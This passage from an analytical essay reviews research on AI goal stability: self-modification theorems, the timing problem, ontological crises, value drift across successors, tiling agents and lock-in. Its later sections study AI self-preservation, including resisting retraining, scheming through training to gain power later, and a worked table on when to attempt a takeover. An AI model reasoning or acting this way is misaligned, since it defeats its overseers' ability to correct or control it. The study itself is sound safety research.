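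The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent could install a new policy that would act suboptimally according to u₁ after some observation it might make next. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so this policy has a lower expected value than π₁, and an agent that chooses optimally by u₁ will not install it. Any policy it does install is also optimal by u₁, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

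A realistic agent can still modify itself in harmless ways, such as by rewriting its code to run faster. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random.

### What the theorems assume

Theorem 16 supports Omohundro's argument in the case of an idealised agent that always chooses optimally and knows exactly how each of its actions would modify it. Everitt and colleagues also let the agent modify itself in any way at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but it strengthens the theorem, since the agent keeps its goal despite having every opportunity to change it.

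Everitt and colleagues also assume that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its self-modifications. They describe this assumption as mainly technical, but it removes all four of Bostrom's exceptions. The agent can't care about its own goals for their own sake, nobody else can notice a change in them and respond, and deleting part of a goal doesn't free any useful memory. In this model, a new goal can affect the world only through what the agent does next, so a realistic agent has nothing to gain by changing its goal. The blackmail case is different because the gang's behaviour depends on the AI's goals.

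Everitt and colleagues also state in a footnote that they consider only changes an agent makes to its own utility function, not the possibility that someone else, such as its creator, changes it back. Their theorems therefore do not cover retraining by developers, the most familiar source of drift. A realistic agent would want to resist retraining for the same reason that it avoids modifying itself, but that does not mean it could.

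Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy in this model, because a policy takes the whole history into account. A program that gradually learns which chess moves work is following a single policy throughout. Theorem 16 assumes that the agent's first policy is already optimal by u₁ in every situation, so it doesn't apply to a system whose goals shift as it learns.

It also doesn't rule out cheating. The chess AI could leave its utility function alone and reprogram the board to show that the AI is winning.

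Everitt and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent could become a "survival agent", which cares only about staying alive to enjoy its perfect score and might be very hard to stop. An agent that began with a harmless interest in chess would then have drifted into D by its own choice. They also mention a milder outcome, in which the agent is so satisfied that it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

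Miller and colleagues would instead say that if an AI gives up a supposed goal because it can get a higher score by tampering with itself, people were mistaken about what it wanted. Its goal was the high score all along, and chess was only a means to it. On this view, the hedonistic agent's final goal never changes, so it isn't a counterexample to goal-content integrity. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, but they differ about what a developer would need to know to predict it. A developer who thought the AI wanted to win at chess would wrongly expect it to protect that goal.

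Even realistic agents have drawbacks, because they reliably protect their goals, including any mistakes in them. If designers specify u₁ badly and later want to correct it, the agent will resist. If they build it to learn its goals gradually from people, with u₁ changing as it learns, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational. They rely on an ordinary idea of instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. They call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's claim about instrumental goals is supposed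 to hold for agents with almost any final goal, however pointless, so it can rely only on means-rationality.

In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, slightly simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose the goal by the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She spends the first day painting but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops. On Southan and colleagues' view, she is never means-irrational, because she worked toward the goal while she had it and had no reason to go on painting once she lost it. The timing problem is that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it still has.

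The obvious reply, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Marian makes a mistake on the first day. She wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button, but she doesn't press it.

Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of something you will need later. If Marian threw away the next day's paint, she would wake up wanting to finish the wall but unable to. But they make an exception for giving up the goal itself, because an agent that drops a goal no longer wants to achieve it by the time it fails to.

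Critics answer that people are means-irrational when they don't take a necessary means to something they want. Whether they succeed doesn't settle this, because someone can take every sensible step and fail through bad luck, or do nothing and get lucky. On this view, Marian is means-irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and pressing the button is a necessary means to it.

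The critics' argument seems stronger. Suppose a woman wants her niece to inherit her house and knows that this requires a signed will, but never signs one. The house goes to someone else after her death, when she no longer has any goals, so she never fails at a goal she still has. She still seems irrational for not signing. If so, the fact that Marian will no longer care on the second day doesn't excuse her on the first. Southan and colleagues could reply that their exception covers only losing a goal, not failing to sign a will, but they would then need to justify it by something other than the timing of the failure.

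One could also deny that irrationality must happen at a particular moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A person who means to write a book but takes every evening off never writes it, though taking any one evening off may not be irrational. This idea comes from work on human action rather than AI, and it is hard to know how far it applies to Marian, since the would-be author wants to write the book throughout, while Marian's goal disappears halfway.

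### Present goals or future goals?

Much of the dispute depends on which goals an agent uses to score the future. Let Vₜ be what the agent values at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises Σ V₀(sₜ) judges every later time by the values it has now. If Marian chooses this way, she presses the button. An agent that maximises Σ Vₜ(sₜ) judges each time by the values it will have then, so it would like to adopt values that are easy to satisfy. These are essentially Everitt and colleagues' realistic and hedonistic agents, respectively.

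Some critics conclude that the timing problem arises only for agents that judge the future by the goals they will have then, or that don't consider the future at all. Suppose two actions would each produce ten paperclips right away, but one would also change the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist immediately afterward will be indifferent between them, while an agent that cares about how many there will ever be will avoid the action that changes its goal.

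Southan and colleagues reject both descriptions. They say short-sightedness is irrelevant to their argument, and they aren't predicting that AIs will change their goals to become more satisfied. They say dropping a goal doesn't have to satisfy anything, because it doesn't dissatisfy anything either.

Their position makes sense if an agent counts only its failures, and counts a failure only if it has the goal at the time. Marian then has no failures whether she presses the button and finishes the wall or doesn't press it and stops caring, so she may do either. But if she judges the second day by what she wants on the first, an unfinished wall counts as a failure whether or not she still cares, so she has to press the button.

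An agent that counted failures the way Southan and colleagues do could drop any goal as soon as it became difficult, so developers who want an AI to finish a long project would have good reason not to build one. The argument for catastrophe also concerns systems that carry out plans despite resistance, and such a system is more likely to judge its future by its current goals.

The two sides also disagree about what a goal is. Southan and colleagues mean an end that an agent intends to bring about. Some of their critics think a goal has to work like a desire, steering the agent's decisions, including those about its own mind, toward an outcome. On this view, an agent that could knowingly give up a goal for no reason hardly had that goal. The critics' usual example is Gandhi, who would presumably have refused to become someone willing to murder. Southan and colleagues reply that a person who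 believes murder is wrong may have a moral reason to refuse, but a claim about all possible superintelligences can't assume that they will have such reasons.

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that it is usually rational to keep it. They deny only that rationality *requires* this. They also accept that an AI might have stable goals for other reasons. Its developers might have made it unable to revise them, it might care about them the way people care about theirs, or it might have a well-being that would suffer if its goals changed.

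These concessions leave the argument for catastrophe mostly intact. If a dangerous goal has to last until T, the agent only has to be likely to protect it, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. But if a rational agent can drop its goals, we can't predict that an AI will keep them just because it is rational. We would also need to know something about how that AI makes decisions, which depends on how people built and trained it.

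### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tries to measure how far rationality alone favours keeping one's desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and supposes that we know nothing about what she wants. He represents her desires by giving each possible world a random score. The scores are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall a given amount above or below it. He then asks what Sia would probably choose in particular decisions.

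In his simplest example, Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or change her desires, in which case she will choose a. If she cares only about the prizes, there is a 50 percent chance that she prefers b, and then she will keep her desires to get it. Otherwise she prefers a, which she will get either way, so she has no reason to keep her desires or to change them.

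Sia might also care whether her desires have changed. She can then bring about three outcomes: keep her desires and take a, keep them and take b, or change them and take a. She will keep her desires if the better of the first two outcomes beats the third. Gallow shows that she is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If the scores for the three outcomes all come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three.

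The tendency grows with the number of options. If there were nine prizes, and the changed desires would always lead Sia to the same one, there would be nine ways to keep her desires and one way to change them, so she would keep them nine times out of ten. Keeping her desires lets her pick the prize she now likes best, whereas changing them leaves the choice to a future self with different tastes.

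In some decisions, Sia would give up her final goal rather than protect it. Suppose her only goal is to press the left-hand one of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right-hand button as many times as possible, and pressing the right-hand button changes it back. If she refuses to give up her goal, she can never press the left-hand button, so her best plan is to press it and let her goal change.

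Gallow assigns probabilities to desires but doesn't know of a natural way to assign them to decisions, so he can't say how often a real superintelligence would face choices like the one with two prizes rather than the one with two buttons. He thinks the mechanism is general enough to apply to many decisions, and calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. But he warns that other considerations could outweigh it in a more complicated choice, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

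Gallow also objects to inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, an AI that resisted retraining might fail and provoke its developers into shutting it down, which could be worse by its present goal than accepting a small change. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one candidate account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. Keeping a goal will often pass that test even when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

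The figures of two in three and nine in ten depend on choosing desires at random, which Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument, so they are not estimates for any real AI. Training might make an AI much more or much less protective of its goals than a randomly chosen agent. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows that developers might counteract the drive to protect goals, perhaps by giving a system the final goal of keeping its other goals open to correction. Researchers have found it hard to give a satisfactory formal description of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

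## Could an agent keep its goals while it learns and is rebuilt?

An agent can lose its final goal even if it wants to keep it. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues that supports goal preservation assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. A real system that learned from experience, or designed a more capable replacement, would have to predict those effects and could get them wrong. It might describe its goal in terms that make no sense once it understands the world better, or have no written goal to copy. Even with a clear goal, it might be unable to check that a smarter successor would pursue it.

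### When a goal's terms stop referring to anything

An agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world may adopt a better model that doesn't contain them. It then has to decide what the goal means before it can plan. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so if the agent switched to it, its goal might not apply to anything in the new model.

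In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of the human mind and discovers that there are no souls.

The AI's next step depends on how it makes decisions. Suppose it scores each possible future by the number of souls in heaven. If it is certain that there are no souls, every future scores zero and it has no reason to do anything. But if it still gives the old picture a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, that chance determines every decision, because futures differ in score only if souls exist. The AI will then go on filling churches as before. Or it might rewrite the goal, perhaps to maximise the number of minds it can copy into a pleasant simulation, and then it might kill people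 to copy them. The original goal doesn't determine which of these happens.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a goal from one model of the world into another. His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. For each square in the new model, de Blanc's program looks for the square, or mixture of squares, in the old model that best corresponds to it. The best translation is the one that lets each model most closely reproduce the other's predictions about where the agent's moves will take it and what it will see.

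In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new five-square corridor corresponded to the ends of the old four-square one. The new second square corresponded to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle square about equally to the old second and third. An agent that wanted the right-hand end would therefore still want it. But an agent that had wanted the old third square would now want the new fourth square, and would value the new middle square about half as much. It is hard to say whether that is the same goal.

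De Blanc's program also found several translations, depending on its random starting point, so two copies of one agent might come out of the same crisis with different goals. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for a large model. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people want AI systems to affect the world, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its inputs.

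The corridor is an easy case because both models make similar predictions about what the agent can observe. The temperature goal might also survive, because thermometers give the same readings whichever theory the agent believes. A goal about souls is harder to keep, because the AI never observed any souls and has nothing to match them with.

Tegmark thinks that learning more about the world can conflict with keeping one's goals. People often change their goals as they learn, and he sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. He also points out that people know evolution shaped them to have descendants but use contraception anyway. An AI that understood itself might likewise disregard the goals its programmers gave it.

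The contraception example doesn't show an agent changing its goals, though, because someone who uses contraception isn't giving up a goal they once had. Tegmark himself says that people are loyal to their desires, such as the desire for sex, and not to the genetic "goal" that produced those desires. The example is better evidence that training can produce goals the trainer didn't intend, which is a reason to expect a bad goal at the start.

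Tegmark also argues that the only goals certain to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent are those stated in physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles. He knows of no such goal that would guarantee human survival. "Certain" is too strong, because physicists may revise those quantities too. De Blanc's example of a goal that may stop being well defined is a temperature. But an AI that adopted a new physics would probably still find it easier to identify paperclips than human welfare. If so, ontological crises threaten benevolent goals more than many dangerous ones.

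### Goals that nobody wrote down

De Blanc's agent has a utility function that it can read and translate. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questions whether advanced AI would have anything like this. In the picture he criticises, an AI consists of general abilities inside a "wrapper", which holds one fixed final goal and directs the abilities toward it, however much they change. People, by contrast, can think about their goals with the same faculties they use for everything else, and sometimes they change them. Nostalgebraist sees no reason why high intelligence should require a wrapper.

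*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a utility function could capture an organism's values. The mechanisms by which organisms tell good from bad evolved at different times, respond to different situations and are mostly implicit. The paper compares these mechanisms with how language models pick up values from texts and human feedback.

A system can keep its goals by copying itself, even if those goals aren't written down. A neural network is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and an exact copy has whatever goals the original had, even if nobody knows where in the network they are. But if the same weights hold both its knowledge and its goals, learning new facts may shift the goals, and neither the system nor its developers can simply put the old goals back into the changed network.

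*The alignment stability problem*, a forum post, argues that an AI that keeps learning after deployment is likely to change its understanding of what its goals mean, even if it never decides to change them. The post also suggests that a system with several goals might end up with only one after reflecting and modifying itself. People usually keep several important values through large changes in belief. For instance, someone who loses their religion typically still wants to help others. But people live for only a few decades and can't do much to rewrite their own brains.

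*Value drift threat models* describes how an AI could lose most of its values by building successors. In its example, an AI has a thousand "shards of desire", one of which is care for humans. The AI designs a successor, which designs another, and so on. Seeking power and building tools are useful in almost any environment, so each successor is likely to inherit those drives. Care for humans lacks this advantage, and each successor may understand it slightly differently, so it could disappear. The AI might also leave out values because it isn't thinking about them when it designs the successor, much as people writing moral philosophy can forget about fun. It might not notice the loss, or might see it as moral progress.

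One reader objected that some momentous choices are easy, since an AI offered the chance to destroy everything would only have to say no. The post answers that a permanent rule to preserve humans would be much harder to get right, because the AI would have to decide what counts as a human.

A commenter on the post suggests that probably only the most central goal in a deep network would be stable, and that even this goal might not survive a lot of learning and the design of successors. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that an AI's dominant drives would protect themselves by keeping other drives from becoming more strongly connected to reward. A commenter on *The alignment stability problem* replies that this might prevent sudden drift but not slow drift over many years.

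These suggestions rest on general reasoning and analogies with people, not on experiments. If they are right, a powerful AI might lose its minor goals between one version and the next, including any small motivation to keep people alive. Redwood Research's estimates partly depend on that motivation.

### Trusting a successor

An AI can't predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls this the Vingean principle. So the AI has to rely instead on general facts about how its successor makes decisions.

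*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies a simplified form of this problem. An agent "tiles" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The agents it describes run into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, meaning that it will either achieve the goal or change nothing important. The parent wants to build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same methods of proof. To approve the child, it needs to reason as follows:

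1. The child will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Anything the child proves is true.
3. So whatever the child does will be safe.

The parent can check the first claim by inspecting the child's design. The second claim is the problem, because the child uses the parent's own methods and the parent would have to prove that those methods never lead to a false conclusion.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

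To see why, let S be any claim, such as "it is safe to switch off the reactor's cooling". Suppose the system accepts that if S has a proof, then S is true. We can then construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then S is true".

1. If L has a proof, so does S. The system could prove L, and could also prove that L has a proof, and S follows from the two together.
2. The system accepts that S is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, S is true.
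3. But that is exactly L, so the system has now proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2, S is true.

The system has concluded that it is safe to switch off the cooling without learning anything about reactors.

The parent could instead build a child with weaker methods of proof, since a stronger system can often show that a weaker one is reliable. But the child would then have to build a still weaker child, and this could continue for only a finite number of generations. Each agent would also be worse at mathematics than its parent, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

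Yudkowsky says the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He is interested in proof because small risks add up over many modifications. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting an AI's goal, a thousand modifications would have about a 63 percent chance of corrupting it at least once. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some risk every time, but a proof is as reliable as its axioms.

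In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard doubts that proof offers this advantage. He argues that an agent has to assume some arbitrary initial probabilities to prove anything about its environment, so its proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a good objection to proofs about the outside world, but it has less force against proofs about how code will behave on a computer chip, which is where Yudkowsky expects early self-modification to take place.

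### How much of the obstacle remains?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around the obstacle. In one, each agent in an endless line uses a slightly different proof system, which lets it trust the next agent but not itself, and no agent's methods fall below a fixed level of strength. Such an agent may never achieve its goal, because at every step it can put off acting and trust its successor to achieve the goal instead. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a general pattern in which the strongest fixes lead to contradictions and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

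Other constructions avoid both problems, but *Vingean Reflection*, an account of a MIRI workshop, still calls the available solutions "by no means satisfactory." Most of the agents could not trust a result they had written in a notebook a week earlier, or save time by copying the decision of an identical agent that had already solved the same problem. Some would want to rewrite themselves every time they examined their own code.

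Researchers have since tried other approaches. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments with a particular causal structure. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver finds that the problem is much easier if the successor may think but not act. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that a parent could prove that proofs of safety will exist in the future, without proving safety directly. The difficulty also arises outside AI safety research. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including some used by game theorists and computer scientists, become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and it offers two replacements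 that avoid this.

Agents that reason with probabilities may not face the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs of tiling for agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In their most realistic theorem, the agent knows what rule it will use to make later decisions but not which actions the rule will select, and it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

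The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know how good its best later action will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. And the environment can't reward or punish the agent for the way it thinks, which excludes the blackmail cases where an agent gains by visibly changing its goal. There is still no realistic theorem for agents with limited computing power.

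An AI might build successors even if nobody finds a way to prove that they would keep its goals. People plan for retirement without proof that they will still want the same things by then. The Löbian obstacle would stop only an agent that insisted on proof. A less cautious agent would go ahead and might lose its goal. A commenter on *The alignment stability problem* also doubts that formal tiling results are relevant to an AI made of neural networks, because it has no explicit goal for a proof to be about.

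### What a competent agent could do about drift

People who expect goals to be stable reply that a sufficiently competent agent with a reason to prevent drift would find a way to prevent it. But the agent also has a reason to become more capable, and that may require accepting some risk of drift.

Suppose an upgrade doubles the number of paperclips an AI can make but has a 10 percent chance of replacing its goal with one that leads to no paperclips. Upgrading multiplies the expected number of paperclips by 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, so the AI upgrades. If it faces the same choice ten times, always upgrading multiplies the expected number by about 357. But the chance that it still wants paperclips at the end is about 35 percent, so it will probably lose its goal even though each upgrade raised the expected number of paperclips.

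The AI would do better if it could reduce the 10 percent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that this is possible. They assume that we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that, with enough investment, people could then build institutions run by AI systems that would pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such values would be locked in, which they define as a large narrowing of the range of likely long-run outcomes.

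Part of their case is that computers can store information almost perfectly. Suppose a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. More efficient codes do even better, and storing data in many places protects it against fires and earthquakes. An AI's values could therefore stay exactly the same for far longer than any human tradition.

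Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but Finnveden and colleagues recognise that a program that runs perfectly can still change its goals in response to what it learns. They therefore suggest ways for an institution to keep its values even if individual AIs sometimes lose theirs. For an important decision, it could start copies of an AI in its original state and tell them only what they need to know. It could show the copies the evidence in different orders and take a majority vote, which would remove random drift. It could often reset AIs on routine tasks to a thoroughly tested state. For longer tasks, AIs that had learned less, and so had less opportunity to drift, could supervise those that had learned more.

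A vote among copies wouldn't help if learning some fact changed them all in the same way. Copies that hadn't learned it could review the decisions of those that had, but Finnveden and colleagues note that a brief summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. An institution that feared drift enough could keep its AIs away from troublesome ideas. It could even halt philosophy and technology, and so avoid ontological crises by never improving its picture of the world. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability on Earth for millions of years because it is compatible with complete stagnation. They are less sure that AIs which keep learning would stay aligned, since they can't rule out every source of drift.

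Their institution begins with AIs that share its goals, and they don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after misaligned AIs took over. A misaligned AI trying to build a better successor would first have to work out how to give a capable system the goals it intended, which its developers had failed to do. It would have some advantages over them, since it could use exact copies of itself for many jobs and, once it had no rivals, could take as long as it liked to test a new design.

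In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel is more sceptical of such safeguards. He expects an adaptable system to find ways around any fixed parts, or to persuade or bribe someone to change them. He argues that having several AIs watch each other doesn't help much either, unless the watchers have suitable motives. He would instead give the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change.

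For goal stability, Goertzel relies on the contraction mapping theorem. As an example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 5 gives 5, 7.5 and 8.75 when starting from 0, and 15, 12.5 and 11.25 when starting from 20. Both sequences approach 10, which the operation leaves unchanged. The theorem guarantees this kind of convergence whenever an operation shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least some fixed proportion. In Goertzel's version, the operation is a period of the system's self-modification, and it acts on a probability distribution over the system's possible states.

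The numbers settle at 10 wherever they begin. Similarly, the theorem can show that a system's goals will eventually stop changing, but they may not be the goals it started with. Goertzel's metagoals for moderated change have a related limitation, because small steps can add up to a large change. He suggests combining the two approaches, so that goals can evolve when this seems manageable and stay fixed when the system is too uncertain. His proofs are only sketches, and he doesn't think the problem has a fully general and realistic solution.

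### Which comes first, stable goals or decisive power?

If an AI's goals settle only once it learns how to keep them, it matters whether it learns this (at time F) before or after it gains decisive capability (at time T). If F comes before T, the AI will still have its goal from F at T. If F comes after T, the AI could take power with a goal it acquired only recently, and whatever goal it has at F could then last for a very long time.

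There is a case for expecting F to come first. The systems in Carlsmith's argument outperform the best humans at scientific research, and building a successor with chosen goals is a research problem. An AI capable enough to overpower humanity might be capable enough to solve that problem. It might not need to solve it before T, however. If it could take over with exact copies of itself, its goal would have to survive only what the copies learned along the way.

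*AGI and Lock-in* gives more support to the opposite order. Finnveden and colleagues expect stability to grow gradually. They don't claim that highly stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI exists, because AI with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop. A dominant group might first secure its values for a few decades, then use that time to work out how to make them last for centuries. Many of the methods in the paper also suit an actor that already has power. Before T, an AI might fall behind its rivals if it stopped learning. It might also lack control over its own training, or have too few computers to consult many fresh copies of itself.

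The paperclip upgrades suggest the same order. An upgrade that would double what the AI can achieve is worth taking if the risk of losing the goal is below 50 percent. Once the AI controls nearly everything within reach, another upgrade might add only 1 percent, and even a 1 percent risk would be too high. An agent that always made the best choice by its current goal could therefore change its goal several times while gaining power but rarely afterward.

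If that is the usual order, requirement (b), that the original goal lasts until T, will often not be met. The system could still have a dangerous goal when it takes power and then preserve it for millions of years, even though no test before deployment could have found that goal.

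## What would an AI do if it expected its goals to change?

An AI that expects to lose its final goal has a reason to behave differently before the goal changes. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could try to seize power now with a 10 percent chance of success, in two years with a 50 percent chance, or in four years with a 90 percent chance. If its goal were secure, it would wait four years. But if developers keep retraining it, each year it may stop wanting paperclips. If a later version with a different goal seized power, the present one would gain nothing. The value of waiting is therefore the chance that the later attempt succeeds multiplied by the chance that the goal survives until that attempt.

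The table gives that value as a percentage of what certain success would bring. The figures are only illustrative, and failure counts as zero.

| Chance of losing the goal each year | Try now | Try in two years | Try in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 20% | 10 | 32 | 37 |
| 40% | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 70% | 10 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

At 20 percent a year, the AI still waits four years, though waiting is worth less than half as much as before. At 40 percent, it tries after two years, and at 70 percent, it tries immediately, even though it will probably fail.

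The AI could also refuse upgrades that might change its goal, make a deal with people, or try to make one with later versions of itself. Its choice depends on what it expects, which may be wrong. It would still hurry to act if it wrongly thought its goal was about to change. If it wrongly thought its goal would stay the same, it would wait, and by the time its chance came it might no longer want to do any harm.

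### Acting early

An AI that hurries acts before it has decisive capability, so people have a better chance of stopping it, though they may still suffer enormous losses. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) warns that an AI acting too early might kill "merely" hundreds of millions of people. It uses the term "Major Strategic Advantage" for enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which is a lower bar than being able to disempower humanity.

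Sotala also points out that an AI might turn on its creators only to gain more freedom to act, or a better position against more powerful AIs, rather than to take over the world. An AI that wanted to protect its current goals might only need to escape retraining, which could take much less power than a takeover. How early an AI would act therefore depends on what it wants and what resources it has.

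### Would waiting keep the goal intact?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the more patient strategy, in which a model whose goal extends beyond its current training task tries to score well in training so that it, or some other AI, will have more power later. The usual explanation is that scoring well will protect the model's goal from change. Carlsmith calls this the goal-guarding hypothesis and distinguishes a strict version from a loose one.

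In the strict version, which he calls the "crystallization hypothesis", a model's goals basically stop changing once it adopts the strategy. Training adjusts whatever keeps a model from scoring better. If the model is already aiming for the highest score, changing its aim can only lower its score, so training improves its skills without changing its goals.

Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills are separate enough for this to work. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes. A machine connected to the altruist's brain reinforces whatever they did when they stack better than expected, and weakens it when they stack worse. On the strict version, the altruist only has to stack as well as possible to keep the same values while becoming a superb bricklayer. Carlsmith thinks they might instead learn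 to love good brickwork and be revolted by bad brickwork, because the same habits of attention and taste would shape both their skill and values.

In the loose version, goals may keep changing, but less than they otherwise would, and not enough to ruin the plan. Carlsmith gives the example of an animal rights activist who is connected to a similar machine and works on a factory farm for decades to donate the wages. The activist might become callous toward the animals nearby but still care enough to give the money away.

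Whether a change in goals ruins an AI's plan depends on how much the present model values the result. If a paperclip maximiser became a blue-paperclip maximiser and had to spend a tenth of its resources on paint, the later model would still be worth about nine-tenths as much to the earlier one. But if an altruist came to care only about bricks, the altruist's money would do nothing for their original causes. Carlsmith is unsure how large the changes would be, but he suspects that if training leaves little room for anything but the highest score, goals that keep changing will probably change a lot.

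A model might also put up with a large change because the alternative is worse. An altruist trapped in the desert might expect an escape attempt to fail and lead the machine to alter them even more. Stacking bricks might then still be the best way to preserve some altruism.

### Goals that float around

Training might also replace one dangerous goal with another, an objection Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose a model would perform equally well in training, as a way to gain power later, whether its goal was to make paperclips or staples. Nothing in training would then keep the goal fixed on paperclips, so it could "float around" among all the goals that lead to the same performance.

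In that case requirement (b) would fail, because the original goal would not last until the system gained power. Requirement (c) could still be met, because it requires only that the system have a dangerous goal at that point. But a paperclip maximiser that foresaw the change in its goal would have little reason to cooperate with its training, since its efforts would only help a future staple maximiser.

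The paperclip maximiser's decision depends on what the staple maximiser would do. If the staple maximiser also expected to be replaced, it would give up on the strategy too and score badly. Training would then not tend to produce it, so the paperclip maximiser's goal would be safe and the strategy would make sense again. But the same reasoning would lead the staple maximiser to adopt the strategy, and training could then replace the paperclip maximiser with it after all. Carlsmith concludes that the strategy seems to work either for all these models or for none. He guesses that a paperclip maximiser that knew training would turn it into a staple maximiser wouldn't adopt the strategy.

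### From surviving training to gaining power

The wait is worthwhile only if the goal survives training and something with enough power later pursues it. Carlsmith calls this second condition "adequate future empowerment".

First, the goal may have to survive more than one training run. In an example adapted from Carlsmith's, a company trains a new model every year, and only the third will be able to escape human control. The first model's goal is to build a certain data structure. Even if this goal survives the first model's training, the third model will come out of a different training run. The first model would have to influence the goals of the second, which would have to do the same for the third. The first model may well help train its successor, but it would also need to know how to shape the successor's goals and get the chance to do so while people were monitoring it.

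The attempt to gain power also has to succeed, and the model's values have to receive a large enough share of that power. If many AIs with different values take over together, some may get very little. Suppose the goal has a 70 percent chance of surviving the first training run and a 50 percent chance of passing to each of two successors. Suppose also that the attempt has a 40 percent chance of success, and that the goal would then get a quarter of the power. The expected share is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or a little under 2 percent of the power at stake.

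A goal can also stay the same but not reach far enough into the future. Carlsmith imagines a model that cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to wait for the chance. If AI progress were faster and the chance came in three months, the same goal would reach far enough.

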